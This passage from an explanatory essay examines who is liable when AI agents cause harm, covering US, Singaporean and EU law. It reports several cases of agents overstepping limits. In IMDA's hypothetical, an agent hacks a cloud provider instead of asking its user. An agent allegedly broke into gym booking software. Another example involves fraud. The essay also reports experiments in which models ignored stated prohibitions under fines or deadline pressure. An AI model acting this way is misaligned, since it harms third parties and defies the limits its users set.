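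A fine can make a prohibition look like a price. In a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, parents picked up their children late from daycare more often after the daycare centers introduced a fine. Okamoto and colleagues saw the same effect in some models. Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier every time when the prompt stated the rule without a fine, but 34% of the time when the prompt mentioned a small fine. For models like this, they recommend leaving the amount of the fine out of the prompt.

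A written prohibition may be unreliable even without a fine. When the prompt described the rule in neutral terms, mentioned the small fine and had an employee plead an urgent deadline, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to follow the law whatever the user asked restored full compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash. To prevent an action, it is safer to remove the agent's ability to take it, for example by denying it permission to delete the hospital's files.

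Existing law suggests which side effects to forbid outright. Ramakrishnan wants developers to have a duty to guard against agents doing things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them, such as fraud. He thinks an agent that pursues goals can have intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. The same acts are also good candidates for prohibition in an agent's objective, because an agent can often recognize them in advance and users seldom have a legitimate need for them. In one of his examples, an agent defrauds somebody to keep its user's online business profitable. The agent's objective should rule this out however large the profit.

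A charge is still the better choice for accidents the agent can't foresee when the files belong to an ordinary firm. If the files are a hospital's only copies of its patients' records, even the risk that remains after the ownership check may be too large, and the company may have to clear its server some other way.

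## Who pays under the law as it stands?

If the company's agent deleted the other firm's files in December 2026, a court would look for a person or a company to pay, because an AI agent can't own money or be sued. An overview in Solicitors Journal found no court case that directly addresses the question, so the answer has to come from a few new statutes, cases about other kinds of software, and ordinary accident law.

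### Blaming the machine

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about discounts for bereaved travelers. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the decision doesn't bind American courts and came from a simple dispute about misleading a consumer. The person harmed in that case was also the airline's customer, which the other firm on the server is not.

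California has a similar rule in AB 316, signed in October 2025 and now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Tort law can excuse a defendant when an independent cause produced the harm. An analysis for the California Legislature warned that developers and users might describe an AI's decision as such a cause, for instance after a system misdiagnosed a patient.

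Under AB 316, the other firm would still have to prove that somebody was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss of its files, because the law does not create strict liability. The company couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it could still argue that the deletion was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was partly at fault. After a very surprising accident, saying that the agent acted on its own is nearly the same as saying that the deletion was unforeseeable. But the unforeseeability argument at least lets the other firm reply that a $40 check would have revealed whose files they were.

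Negligence is also the likely standard elsewhere in the United States. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Another law professor, Anat Lior, adds that a court can sometimes infer fault from the accident alone, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would extend this idea.

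The American cases so far mostly concern what chatbots tell their users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed several claims over a 14-year-old's death, based partly on the chatbot's design, to go forward, but it did not decide who was right. Courts may soon hear cases about agents. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the break-in at Hugging Face. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties want to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse. A federal statute could add to state rules such as AB 316 or replace them.

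### Why the agent is not an employee

If an employee had carelessly deleted the files by hand, the company would have to pay even if it had chosen, trained and supervised that employee well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. If it applied to an AI agent, the other firm would not have to prove that the company itself made a mistake.

Vicarious liability holds one party responsible for a wrong that another committed, but software isn't a legal person and so can't commit one. Solicitors Journal cites a non-binding statement on English law from July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior practitioners and academics. The taskforce found the doctrine hard to apply directly to AI systems. But an employer may still be vicariously liable when a human employee causes harm by using AI at work. In the server example, this would cover an employee who carelessly told the agent to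 clear everything, but not one who made a sensible request that the agent carried out badly.

A legislature could treat the agent as an employee when assigning liability, but the usual test for employment would then give companies a reason to supervise it less. Employers are generally liable for harm caused by employees, whose work they have the right to direct, but not for harm caused by independent contractors, who decide for themselves how to do a job. Suppose two companies use the same agent. One restricts it to named folders, approves every deletion and reads the logs. The other gives it full access and a one-line request. The first company's agent looks more like an employee, so the second company would have a better chance of escaping liability even though it took less care. AB 316 might not prevent this, because it only bars a defense, and the victim normally has to prove that the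 worker was an employee.

Rules about authority raise a similar problem, because a company that answers only for what it authorized benefits when its agent ignores instructions. Singapore's Court of Appeal avoided this problem for simpler software in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), after a glitch led a trading program to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority asked what the programmer had known when writing the program, which is much less useful to ask about an agent that makes choices nobody programmed.

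Lee and colleagues describe a proposal by Daniel Gervais and John Nay for getting around these difficulties. It would attribute an agent's conduct to its developer, deployer or user without making the agent a legal person. The proposal's five factors for deciding when a court should treat that conduct as intentional include how far the system departed from a human's directions and whether anybody can explain its behavior. These factors are not yet a recognized legal test.

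### Alice and the midnight booking

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than 20 people, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta, to consider these questions. The resulting IMDA discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (May 2026), makes no policy recommendations. The group looked briefly at agency law but concentrated on contract and negligence, which most members thought could deal with many cases.

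They tested negligence on a hypothetical case in which a user, Alice, tells her personal assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. She has instructed it to ask before doing anything with a large impact. Her card details are in an online document that the agent can't open because the cloud provider's service is down for maintenance. The agent recognizes that it ought to ask her, reasons that she is asleep and the class may fill up, and hacks the provider's servers. The attack prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers become victims of identity theft. Axios reports a similar case from Australia, where a man wanted a place in a full gym class and his agent allegedly broke into the booking software and gave him another person's spot.

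The cloud provider and its customers would have trouble proving almost every part of a negligence claim. In Singapore, they would have to show that their relationship with the defendant was close enough to create a duty of care. The business that supplied Alice's agent had no particular connection with them, and courts hesitate to recognize a duty to the whole world. Everyone involved may also have taken reasonable precautions. Alice had asked for approval requests, and constant monitoring would defeat much of the purpose of an assistant that works at night. Even if somebody was careless, the model's training, the assistant's design and Alice's instructions may all have contributed to the harm. The agent's written reasoning is evidence of what went wrong, but such reasoning doesn't always accurately describe how a model reached its decision.

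The victims would also have to show that their type of loss was foreseeable, though Herbosch noted that the exact accident need not be. In IMDA's example, a company that deploys a trading agent can foresee financial losses, even if it can't foresee that the agent will cause them by stealing from other people's accounts. Hacking by a personal assistant is harder to classify as a type of harm the supplier should have expected. Some members replied that everybody knows agents are unpredictable, so whoever builds or uses one accepts the risk. Others doubted that a court could work with such a general kind of foresight.

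The group also discussed strict liability. Victims could claim from any of several businesses, such as the developer and the deployer, which would then split the damages. Or the law could name one business to pay first and recover the others' shares later. Supporters liked that victims would no longer have to trace fault through a complicated system. Critics objected that a business that tested its agent thoroughly would be treated the same as one that didn't, and that businesses could be liable for losses that spread without limit. Possible compromises include capping damages, restricting strict liability to high-risk uses, and covering only victims one or two steps removed from the agent.

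### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has chosen a limited form of liability without fault. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It covers software, including AI systems used through the cloud, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Victims must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, but they don't have to prove carelessness. This liability is narrower than the strict liability in Shavell's model. If an agent checks who owns files before deleting them but still deletes the wrong ones in 0.5% of runs, a court would have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect better.

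Two of the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, fit unlisted side effects well. A manufacturer can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects of a product", and one that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. But a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defense for that type of product. Developers will probably use this defense when a model does something that no known test would have revealed. Courts will then have to reconcile it with the recital on unexpected behavior.

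| Who can be liable | When |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer, including a business that puts its own brand on the agent or builds one for its own use | The agent is defective |
| The maker of a component, such as the underlying model | The component made the agent defective |
| A business that substantially modifies the agent and then supplies it or puts it into service | The agent is defective, unless the defect lies in a part it did not modify |
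| The importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU |
| A warehousing and delivery business | The manufacturer is outside the EU, and there is no importer or representative inside it |
| A distributor, and some online platforms | It fails to name a responsible business within a month of a victim's request |

A company that only buys and uses an agent is not on this list. If several businesses are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and no contract can take that right away.

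The European Union's directive compensates people, not companies, and only for three kinds of loss: death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm; damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work; and the loss of data that isn't used for work. If a defective agent ruins a laptop where a freelance designer keeps family photos and invoices, the designer can claim for the laptop, because it is partly for private use. The designer can also claim for deleted photos, but not for deleted invoices or a contact list used for both work and private life. If a free backup exists, there may be no loss to claim. Purely financial losses don't count by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with the position of JPMorgan's customers, who bear the losses that the bank's AI agent causes. The directive would not help them recover the money.

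The law helps victims prove their claims. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Victims don't have to explain how an AI system works to qualify for this help. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

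Agents already on sale stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial change through an update or continued learning can make an agent count as a new product. National laws put the directive into effect. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October, to apply from December 9. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Austrian government's bill had not reached parliament five days before the deadline.

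The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, which would have made it easier for victims, including businesses, to prove carelessness under national law. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026, where Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act works largely through fines, which deter harm but don't compensate victims.

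### One deletion, two legal systems

Suppose the company bought its agent from a developer and skipped the ownership check. The agent deletes files that would cost the other firm $10,000 to recreate.

In California, the other firm would probably sue the company for negligence. Skipping an easy check is good evidence of carelessness, and AB 316 stops the company from blaming the agent. The firm could also sue the developer if, for example, the developer knew about such deletions and did nothing. Suppose a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the company, 30% to the developer and 10% to the other firm for keeping no backup. The firm would recover $9,000 of its $10,000 loss. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, so the firm could collect the full $9,000 from the company, which could then seek the developer's share.

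This assumes the court treats the files as damaged property. In 2019, the California Supreme Court refused claims by businesses that had lost income after a gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents from their homes, because the losses were purely financial. The other firm has a stronger case because it lost its own files. But a California appeals court held in 2003 that a lost database was not a "direct physical loss" under an insurance policy, and the company's lawyers could argue that tort law should treat lost files similarly.

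In Germany, the new product rules would not help the other firm, because it is a company and the files are for work. It would have to rely on section 823 of the German Civil Code, which covers careless damage to property and certain similar rights. German courts can treat deleting data as damage to the disk that holds it, but here the disk belongs to the hosting provider. Lawyers dispute whether a business has a protected right in the data itself. If the court recognizes one, the careless company would probably pay. Otherwise the firm would probably bear the loss, unless its contract with the hosting provider covers it.

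| Loss | Who probably bears it in California | Who probably bears it in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's files, after the company skipped the check | The company, perhaps with the developer, if the files count as property | The company, if the firm has a protected right in the data; otherwise the firm |
| The firm's files, although the company ran the check | The firm, unless the developer was careless | The firm, unless the developer was careless and the data is protected |
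| A private person's photos, deleted by a defective agent | Whoever was careless; strict product liability for software is unsettled | The developer, even if it was careful, for an agent covered by the new rules |
| Income lost by the firm's customers | The customers | The customers |

If a defect in an agent deleted someone's holiday photos and a small firm's payroll records, a German court could therefore order the developer to pay for the photos, while the developer might owe nothing for the payroll records. The directive excludes professional data because, according to its recitals, covering it could have led to an excessive number of lawsuits.
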